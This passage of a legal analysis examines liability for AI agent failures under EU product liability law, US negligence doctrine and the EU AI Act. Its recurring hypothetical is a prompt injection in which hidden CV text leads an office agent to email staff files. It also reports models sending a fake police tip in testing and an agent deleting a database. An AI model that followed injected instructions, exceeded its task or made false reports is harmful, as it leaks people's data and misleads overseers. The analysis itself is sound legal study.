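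| An employee | The agent deletes her family photos from a shared drive | Yes, if she used them only privately and has no free way to restore them |
| An applicant | An unfair rejection | No, discrimination alone isn't enough |

Product law therefore expects manufacturers to foresee a broad range of uses and conditions, but it covers only a narrow list of losses. Common agent failures, such as leaked files, mistaken payments and deleted business records, mostly fall outside that list. Jason Lemkin couldn't have used the directive to claim for his database at Replit, because the records were for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for companies that sell an agent under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer.

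The firm must rely on its contract with the builder, which may cap what the builder owes. The directive's ban on such caps protects only people whose injuries the directive covers. The employees have a better claim under data protection law, mainly against the firm as their employer. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear of misuse after a leak can itself count as damage. So the firm may have to compensate its staff without being able to pass the cost on to the builder whose agent sent the files.

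The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. By late October 2026, the European Parliament's centrist groups disagreed over new AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

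### National laws four days before the deadline

The Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only Hungary as finished and listed 13 countries, including France and Spain, that had made no significant progress. By August, Croatia and Lithuania had also adopted laws, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, later updated).

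Germany's parliament scheduled its vote on product liability reform for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the law had passed. German consumers will be able to claim for defective apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government still hadn't put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, calls the new rules more relevant than the AI Act for small firms that build software.

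If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, the delay matters to victims, because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the national law changes, a court has to apply the old law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as it can.

National versions will also differ. Finland's draft leaves out the state-of-knowledge defence, which Germany keeps except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty, a change Faegre Drinker expects to help claimants. The same agent failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

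### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary by the American Law Institute. Under its test for a defective design, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. Some states put more weight on what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test.

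In the office case, the alternative could be an email tool that sends files only to approved addresses. The builder would probably object that this makes the agent less useful. The plaintiff could cite the experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which enforced rules didn't make narrow agents less useful, though the evidence is weaker for an agent with open-ended work. American product liability also normally requires physical injury or damage to other property, so for a leak alone the employees would have to argue negligence or a breach of privacy law.

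#### Misuse and altered products

In American law, foreseeable misuse may reduce the damages but doesn't normally defeat a claim, whereas a buyer's alteration of the product can. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production process, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a design that the buyer had made dangerous.

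The same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard, even when the removal rules out a claim that the design was defective.

A deployer that switches off an agent's approval step resembles the supermarket. Under these two rulings, the builder might have a good defence to a design claim but might still have had a duty to explain what the approval step prevents. The comparison fails if the builder supplied the switch, because a menu setting is part of the product, whereas the buyer made the hole in the gate.

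#### Component makers

Under the *Restatement*, the seller of a component is liable for a dangerous product another company built around it only if the component itself was defective, or if the seller substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A developer that sells access to a general model and knows nothing about the finished agent therefore has a good argument that it isn't liable, though the argument is weaker if its engineers helped design the agent.

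The EU starts from a similar idea but puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. Once a claimant has shown that a defective component made the product defective, the component's maker has to prove that the fault lay in the product's design or in the instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. In a prompt injection case, the developer could blame the builder for giving the agent too much access, and the builder could blame the developer for a model that can't reliably separate instructions from data.

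### Courts and AI as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent American case to test these rules on a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the company's app, Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged, among other things, that the app didn't properly check users' ages.

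In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Conway wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

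The ruling decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Other courts have been less receptive to claims about algorithms. In *Rodgers v. Christie* in 2020, a federal appeals court refused to treat a risk-scoring tool for bail decisions as a product under New Jersey law. In July 2025, a New York appeals court dismissed product claims over social media recommendation algorithms that the plaintiffs said had helped radicalise the gunman in the 2022 Buffalo shooting. The court relied largely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

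Conway's distinction between design and expression could make product liability claims easier to bring against agents than against chatbots. Sending a file or deleting a folder is an action by the software, and the lack of a limit on the email tool is clearly part of the design. A false statement in a shortlist is closer to expression. European law may draw a similar line, since the directive treats software as a product but excludes information.

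Congress could also change the law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing to hold both makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for its misuse.

### When a warning is enough

The European Union's machinery regulation requires a manufacturer first to remove hazards through design or minimise them, then to add protection against those that remain, and only then to warn users about what is left. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer likewise can't make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect.

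American law is similar. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer can't rely on a warning that would leave a significant risk if it could reasonably have adopted a safer design. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a prominent label that told him not to, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence of a safer design that competitors already used. The Autopilot case likewise went to a jury despite the warnings in Tesla's manual.

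Warnings work for risks that design can't reasonably remove, if the reader can act on them. An agent that summarises a lease may get a date wrong. A builder can reasonably tell the user to check the dates before signing, since the lease is available and checking takes a minute. A warning about hidden text in CVs is much less useful, because the manager can't see the text. It is a poor substitute for restricting what the agent can do after reading a CV.

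Builders may respond by offering the restriction as an option and leaving the choice to the customer. New York's highest court accepted a version of this approach in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a bus company had declined to buy reversing alarms and a bus later backed into one of its drivers. The manufacturer was not liable because the buyer knew the product well and knew that the alarm was available, the buses were reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer could weigh the risk. A bank with its own security team might be such a buyer for an agent, but a 40-person firm that has never heard of prompt injection probably isn't. A builder that sells to small firms would therefore be safer switching the restriction on by default.

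## How predictable must an agent's failure be for a negligence claim to succeed?

In the United States, the employees in the office case would probably have to sue for negligence (carelessness that harms someone else), since product liability normally requires physical injury or damage to property. An employee would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, that the breach and the harm were linked closely enough for liability to be fair (proximate cause), and that the law recognises her injury. Foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have predicted, affects whether she can prove duty, breach and proximate cause.

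Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, explains in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that a negligence claim requires only the category of harm to have been foreseeable, not the exact accident. Lawyers can still disagree about how broad that category should be.

### Three descriptions of the same leak

- "An AI agent causes harm." Anyone could predict this, but it gives the builder no idea what to prevent.
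- "An agent that can open private files and send email leaks the files after reading hostile text." David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was warning about this kind of failure in December 2025, and security researchers had already extracted data through the Comet browser agent.
- "An agent reads white text on the second page of a CV, opens the staff folder and emails 40 records to a particular address." Nobody could predict this.

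The employees will prefer the middle description and the builder the last one. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects the same split in other lawsuits over agents, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and defendants stressing how strange the chain of events was.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

| Element | Who decides | What must be foreseeable | In the office case |
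| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The judge | Depends on the state | Did the builder owe the firm's employees any care over their files? |
| Breach | Usually the jury | A risk large enough to justify a precaution | Should the builder have restricted the email tool? |
| Proximate cause | Usually the jury | Harm of the same general kind as the risk | Is a leak to a stranger the kind of harm the restriction would have prevented? |

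The disagreement about duty goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally knocked loose a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because it couldn't have foreseen harm to someone in her position. The dissenting judge thought everyone owes a general duty of care and wanted to consider foreseeability under proximate cause.

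States still differ on how to decide whether a duty exists. Abungu reports that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, and that Oregon's effectively presume it. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. New York's judges examine the facts of each case, so they may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

Whether a negligence claim over leaked data succeeds can depend more on which US state's law applies than on how predictable the leak was. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the records of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre. Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer must take reasonable care of such data, and that the hackers' crime didn't remove that duty. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a state employee accidentally emailed the personal details of 4,757 people to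 about a thousand recipients. Georgia's highest court found no general duty to protect that information. Both defendants held the data themselves, so they are more like the firm in the office case than like the builder.

Breach depends on the risk the defendant took, not on the harm that followed. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent, though they will owe very different damages.

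A well-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a firm receives one CV a year containing instructions to steal files, one such attack in 35 works (roughly the rate in the GPT-6 Sol test), and a leak costs $100,000. The expected loss is about $2,860 a year. If restricting the email tool costs $500 a year in money and inconvenience, the builder should have restricted it under this test.

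The builder's lawyer could instead divide the leak into 50 equally likely chains of events. Each chain has an expected cost of $57, which would not justify a $500 restriction on its own, but the same restriction stops all 50. Describing the failure too narrowly therefore leads to the wrong conclusion about breach, because it compares the full cost of a precaution with a small part of its benefit.

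Proximate cause is easier to dispute. Connecticut's highest court asked in 1983 whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", and courts have accepted some unlikely sequences of events. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court found the death foreseeable. Other claims fail because the type of injury, the sequence of events or the victim was too unexpected. A leak to a stranger would probably satisfy proximate cause. If the stranger used a leaked address to burgle an employee's home, the employee would have a harder case against the builder.

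### Abungu's proposal for the duty stage

Abungu expects developers to argue that nobody could have predicted a particular failure because nobody fully understands how a neural network reaches its decisions. Several legal scholars see this difficulty as a reason to doubt that negligence law can cope with AI.

Abungu replies that the opacity results from developers' choices. He uses the idea of abstraction from computer science, in which an engineer specifies a component only by its inputs and outputs. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and doesn't consider where the beans come from. AI developers similarly aim for accuracy and accept whatever internal rules training produces. They could use a decision tree, whose rules a person can read, but they usually reject such models as less accurate or harder to scale. They also choose to let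 an agent plan its own steps. Abungu thinks it unfair for developers to benefit from these choices and then use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

He would change only the duty stage. In states such as New York, judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from misuse of a developer's agent, a malfunction, or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). In Iowa and Nebraska, judges would deny a duty only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security. Oregon would keep its current approach. Juries in every state would still consider the details when deciding breach and proximate cause.

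In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that schedules operations at a hospital wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under New York's approach, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and the judge might end the case on that ground. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the case involved a personal injury from one of the causes the rule lists. The family would still have to convince a jury that the developer had been careless in designing, testing or releasing the agent.

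The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, including claims for harm to mental well-being. The agent must also manage a sequence of steps itself, or write and run its own code without human prompting. The office agent is autonomous enough, but the leak isn't a personal injury. An employee who became ill because of it might qualify, but one who only lost money wouldn't.

Abungu's point about choice is only partly convincing. Nobody can make a decision tree that reads CVs and answers email, so a company can't sell this product without using an opaque model. Companies do have a real choice about which tools to connect and when to require approval, but the builder often makes that choice rather than the developer.

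The rule doesn't depend on the argument about opacity, since a category of harm can be foreseeable whether or not anyone could have built a more transparent model. It is also hard to think of an injury caused by an agent's failure that would fall outside his categories. In practice, the rule would nearly remove foreseeability from the test for duty, as Arizona has done. It would mainly let more plaintiffs reach the stage where they can demand the developer's logs and test results.

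### Herbosch on existing law

Herbosch thinks courts can reach a similar result with the law they have. Developers know that their systems make mistakes, and they can tell from a system's task what damage those mistakes will do. A diagnostic tool will misread scans, for instance, and a self-driving car will hit things. He compares relying on an agent with taking any other risk. Doctors, for example, don't have to save every patient, but they mustn't take unreasonable risks.

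This argument is harder to apply to general-purpose agents. Herbosch describes current systems as "weak" AI that performs specific tasks, and accepts that future "strong" AI might make even the category of harm unpredictable. An agent sold "for any office task" fits neither description well. But its builder knows which tools it has, and can foresee many categories of harm from them without a list of tasks. An agent that can send email, delete records and make payments can leak data, destroy it or send money to the wrong person, whatever task the user gives it. Predicting harm from the agent's tools is harder if it can run code, because it can then do things for which nobody gave it a specific tool.

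Proving that carelessness caused the harm is a bigger problem. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch points out that a victim may be unable to tell whether a well-made system would have made the same mistake. Test results can sometimes help. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the number of successful attacks from 119 to 11. If a builder had left out those safeguards and an attack had succeeded, a court could estimate a 91% chance that they would have stopped it, which easily meets the civil standard of "more likely than not".

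If a safeguard would have stopped only 40 of the 119, the probability is 34%, and the victim would normally receive nothing. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule, which would award the victim 34% of the loss. Courts use this rule mainly in medical cases. The calculation requires tests that resemble the real attack, and few builders publish any.

### Weil's case for going beyond negligence

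Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, also wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly, but when they assess proximate cause. A developer could then be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if the particular harm was unexpected.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies the requirement to prove negligence as one of the main gaps in current law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI development to using dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous, so people who do them pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil accepts that applying this category to software would be a substantial innovation.

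In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them afterwards. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed a risk of catastrophe. The dynamite comparison suits the models that broke into Hugging Face better than an agent that sorts CVs. A court could reasonably find it abnormally dangerous to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with its refusals weakened, but it would be much harder to say the same of office software that thousands of firms use every day.

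In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers to extend negligence. He argues that its flexibility suits models with so many uses, and that it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. He would let people recover for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. This might help the office employees more than Abungu's rule would, since a human assistant who sent confidential files to a stranger could well have committed such a wrong. Ramakrishnan also wants a malfunction rule, under which some failures would get a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

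### Objections to a broad view of foreseeability

After a leak, jurors may feel that anyone could have seen it coming, especially if the category of failure is broad. Courts try to prevent this hindsight bias by judging defendants on what they knew or should have known at the time. A judge could make this rule stricter by asking for a warning, incident or test result from before the failure. The office employees could easily provide one. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Few outsiders would have listed this kind of failure beforehand, but developers will now find it harder to call the next false report unforeseeable.

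When a negligence claim can rely on earlier test results, a company that tests thoroughly creates evidence against itself. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, while the companies that could discover it have the least incentive to look. Ramakrishnan likewise expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The "should have known" standard only partly solves this, because the victim still has to show what a proper test would have found.

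Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable and let developers rebut that presumption with published analyses and independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. Testing would then help a company's defence. But the sample would go out of date whenever users found new tasks for the agent, as with probabilistic ODDs.

Critics also fear unlimited liability. If the category is "any injury from a malfunction", and the agent can do almost anything, the developer seems to owe a duty to everyone for everything. Abungu answers that his proposal covers only personal injury and that plaintiffs would still have to prove breach and proximate cause. These requirements would limit how often developers pay damages, but developers would still have to pay to defend more cases up to trial, and some would settle weak claims to avoid that expense. Covering only personal injury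 also excludes many of the people whom office agents are most likely to harm.

A developer or builder can also blame other people's later choices. In the office case, it could point to the firm, which connected the staff files, and the applicant, who wrote the malicious text. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable, though some require it to have been especially foreseeable. Herbosch doubts that a deployer's carelessness will often excuse a developer.

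The builder has a weak argument here because it could expect customers to connect their files, and hostile text is the danger that a restricted email tool guards against. The model's developer has a better argument because it chose neither the tools nor the files. The builder's position would improve if the firm had ignored a specific warning about staff records.

The firm may also be negligent. Herbosch would ask whether it chose a suitable agent and supervised it properly, and would expect more of a deployer that understood the risks. He would expect somewhat less of people who supervise routine work, because it is hard to stay alert through hundreds of approvals. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists deviation from the assigned task as a factor in liability. This favours the firm, because its manager asked for a shortlist and the agent sent out private files. A jury could also divide the fault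 between companies, as the Autopilot jury did between Tesla and the driver.

The most serious objection concerns harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. In the Opus 4.6 tests, 7% of attacks succeeded even with the safeguards on. If reasonable care required only those safeguards, victims of the successful attacks would receive nothing, even though the builder could have predicted roughly how many attacks would succeed.

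A broader view of foreseeability doesn't help these victims, because a defendant can foresee a risk and still be reasonable in taking it. Jurors could still find the builder negligent if they decided that an agent with a 7% failure rate shouldn't have had access to staff files. Otherwise, compensation would have to come from strict liability, as Weil proposes, or from insurance or a public fund. Herbosch also favours strict liability for developers in many cases, with society sharing the cost when AI brings wide public benefits.

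### The US liability debate in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that it wouldn't tolerate delays.

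This policy assumes that victims can win. Weil warned in the same report that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that perhaps nobody would be liable. The main federal hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, Carolina Rossini also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule would be enough, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

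Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with a will of their own. He told a Reuters event on 25 September that agents are tools, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026). He said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed the systems following someone's instructions. He also thought the FTC might be able to use its existing powers over undisclosed data breaches against AI developers. His conference remarks don't bind a court.

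Ferguson's approach is useful because it would make it hard to blame the software itself, but it handles prompt injection poorly. The manager told the office agent to shortlist applicants, and the applicant hid text in a CV telling it to send the files. If liability depended only on who gave the instruction, the applicant alone would be liable, even though the builder had made an agent that followed instructions found in a CV.

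Two federal proposals differ on whether reasonable care should be a defence. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If an agent hacked someone's system despite reasonable limits, the victim would bear the loss under the first proposal, while the developer would bear it under Trahan's draft.

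Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would make developers of certain large models strictly liable to people who weren't using the system, if the model did something that would be a negligent or intentional wrong if a human did it. A narrower California law, Assembly Bill 316, took effect in January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself under that law by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still present evidence that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

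## What must a provider foresee under the EU AI Act when its agent has no single purpose?

The EU AI Act makes some providers work out what they should foresee before they sell a system, and document it for the authorities, whereas courts usually decide what a company should have foreseen only after someone has been harmed. The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and it classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. Classification is straightforward for software that only ranks job applicants, but for an agent sold "for any office task", someone must first decide which uses count as the agent's own. The office agent's builder is its provider because it sells the agent under its own name.

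### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends it, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for this is what the provider has written in its instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documents, so a provider can't rely on a private intention that its advertisements contradict. Because the definition includes conditions, a provider can also limit the inputs or users, for instance by offering an agent only for documents that a firm's own staff wrote.

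Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The misuse needn't be malicious or chosen by a human. Suppose a builder sells an agent only for arranging interviews, and a customer's separate personnel agent starts sending it applications to rank. If the interview agent ranks them, the interaction between the two agents has resulted in misuse, and the builder may still have been able to foresee it.

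Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so the two categories don't overlap. Some uses fall outside both. If a programmer rebuilt the interview agent to operate a crane, the builder would not have intended that use or had any reason to expect it.

### Risk management and testing

The provider of a high-risk system has to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Under *Article 9*, it must:

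- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that show up in data collected after the sale;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The provider has to put safer design before added controls, and both before information and training for deployers, much as under the machinery regulation. It only has to deal with risks it can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, the provider of an office agent can restrict the email tool, but it can't stop applicants from hiding text in their CVs.

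The Act is less clear about how much a provider must do about misuse. The step on adopting measures refers only to the risks of intended use, so read literally, it would let a provider evaluate a misuse and then do nothing about it. But a later paragraph of the same article requires the provider to reduce the risks evaluated in any of the steps as far as technically feasible. Under Recital 65, one of the Act's explanatory notes, providers should also take measures against foreseeable misuse, but these shouldn't require them to give the system specific additional training. This exception makes sense for a builder that bought its model from another company. Such a builder can still restrict tools, add an approval step or warn the deployer.

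The testing duty is tied more closely to the intended purpose. Before the sale, the provider must test that the system performs consistently for that purpose, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A company that sells only CV-screening software might set a threshold under which hidden text changes the ranking in fewer than one case in 1,000. No single threshold would work for "any office task", because an error rate that is harmless in meeting summaries could be unacceptable in a shortlist. The provider would need a separate threshold for each use, which is close to what Khlaaf proposed.

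### Instructions, oversight and robustness

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to tell the deployer the agent's intended purpose and the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity shown in tests. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could worsen those results or create risks. In the office case, the firm would therefore learn how often attacks using hidden instructions had succeeded in tests, and that a successful attack does more damage if the agent can open staff files. Few buyers of finished agents currently get comparable information.

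Human oversight must also cover foreseeable misuse. *Article 14* requires oversight measures that match the system's risks and autonomy. The provider either builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

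A stop button would have done little in the office case, where the agent could have emailed the files before anyone noticed. An approval step before each outgoing email would have given the manager a chance to intervene. A safe state is also harder to define for an agent than for a car. If someone stops the agent halfway through moving 500 records between two databases, the result may be worse than if the agent had finished or never started.

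Hostile text falls under Article 15. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits this description well, since the hidden text changes the agent's use from shortlisting applicants to stealing files. The measures only have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider doesn't break the law merely because one attack succeeds. But a provider that knows the model can't reliably separate instructions from data would struggle to justify relying on the model alone.

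The applicant's hidden text is probably not a "misuse" in the Act's sense, because the manager is using the agent to shortlist applicants and the agent encounters the text while doing so. If shortlisting is an intended use, CVs written to manipulate the agent are a foreseeable risk of that use, and all four articles apply to them.

### How the Act came to cover general-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal already defined intended purpose and misuse. Its definition of intended purpose, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, is the same as the final Act's. That definition suited products such as exam-scoring software, whose providers know what customers will do with them. The proposal's definition of misuse ended with the words "interaction with other systems".

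Two later drafts tried to deal with systems that have many purposes. In December 2022, the Council of the EU (which represents national governments) proposed applying adapted high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use in a high-risk way. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people would misuse the system anyway. The European Parliament's 2023 text, which Digital Policy Alert also reproduces, added "including other AI systems" to the definition of misuse and would have measured misuse against the purpose given in the instructions for use. The final Act kept Parliament's addition about AI systems but dropped its reference to the instructions and the Council's rule.

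Instead, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. As European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the Act regulates these models by their capabilities and AI systems by their risks. The developer of the model inside the office agent has duties under that chapter whatever the agent's purpose. The Act also defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. But it sets no separate risk management duties for these systems, so the builder's duties still depend on the 2021 definition of intended purpose.

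The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a set of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but doesn't define the term.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The most direct official answer for general-purpose agents is in four paragraphs of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Under paragraph 10, a system's intended purpose is distinct from its foreseeable misuse, and affects both whether the system is high-risk and whether it meets the requirements. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's functions and uses with "no ambiguity", including every context they intend it for.

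Under paragraph 12 of the draft, an authority assessing a system with many purposes would look at all of the provider's material, including contracts, usage policies and advertisements. If this material presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the authority should treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies "in particular" where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

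Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Any limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material. So leaving a use unaddressed broadens the intended purpose, just as leaving a condition unaddressed broadens a permissive operational design domain.

Under paragraph 13, providers classify their own systems and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. A provider in doubt can ask those authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk.

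The guidelines will matter in practice, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading and advises any provider that departs from it to keep its reasons on file (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026). The Commission took comments until 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of 2026. It doesn't appear to have adopted them by 5 December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

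### The office agent as a recruitment tool

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. A builder that advertises its agent "for any office task" has described it as broadly applicable. Ranking CVs is feasible for an agent that can read files, and many offices hire people. If the builder's documents contain no consistent limits, the draft guidelines imply that the builder intended the agent for recruitment, even if nobody at the company thought about that use.

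The same phrase would cover other high-risk uses, such as checking loan applicants' creditworthiness in a bank office or scoring exams in a school office. The builder would have to assess those uses too, or exclude them.

Some hiring tasks may fall outside the high-risk category. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines allow an exception for purely preparatory work, such as classifying documents without assessing the case itself, unless the system profiles people. A program that only files CVs by vacancy could probably use the exception, but not if it also scored the applicants, because scoring people from their personal data is profiling.

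The table shows how the builder's material and the customer's behaviour could change the result.

| Situation | How the use counts | What follows for the builder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The builder sells the agent "for any office task" without limits, and the manager ranks CVs | Intended, under the draft guidelines | The agent is high-risk, and the duties cover recruitment |
| The terms forbid recruitment, but an advertisement shows the agent ranking CVs | Intended, under the draft guidelines | The same |
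| All the material clearly excludes recruitment and every other high-risk use, but the manager ranks CVs anyway | Foreseeable misuse | The agent isn't high-risk, so *Article 9* doesn't apply to it |
| The builder sells the agent for scoring exams and clearly excludes recruitment, but a school's manager ranks CVs with it | Foreseeable misuse | The agent is already high-risk because of the exams, so the builder must evaluate this misuse |
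| A customer's programmer rebuilds the agent to operate a crane | Neither | The builder had no duty to plan for it |

The third situation shows a gap in the Act. Foreseeable misuse doesn't make a system high-risk by itself, and only providers of high-risk systems must evaluate such misuse. A builder that words its exclusions consistently can therefore avoid this duty, even if it knows many customers will ignore the exclusions. The draft requires clear wording but doesn't require the agent to refuse CVs. Similarly, Tesla's manual accurately described Autopilot's limits, but the car let drivers exceed them.

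CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a similar hypothetical, in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at a company does so anyway. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the rules a "massive time bomb" because a company that changes a system's purpose can become its provider without realising it. The next section covers that transfer of duties.

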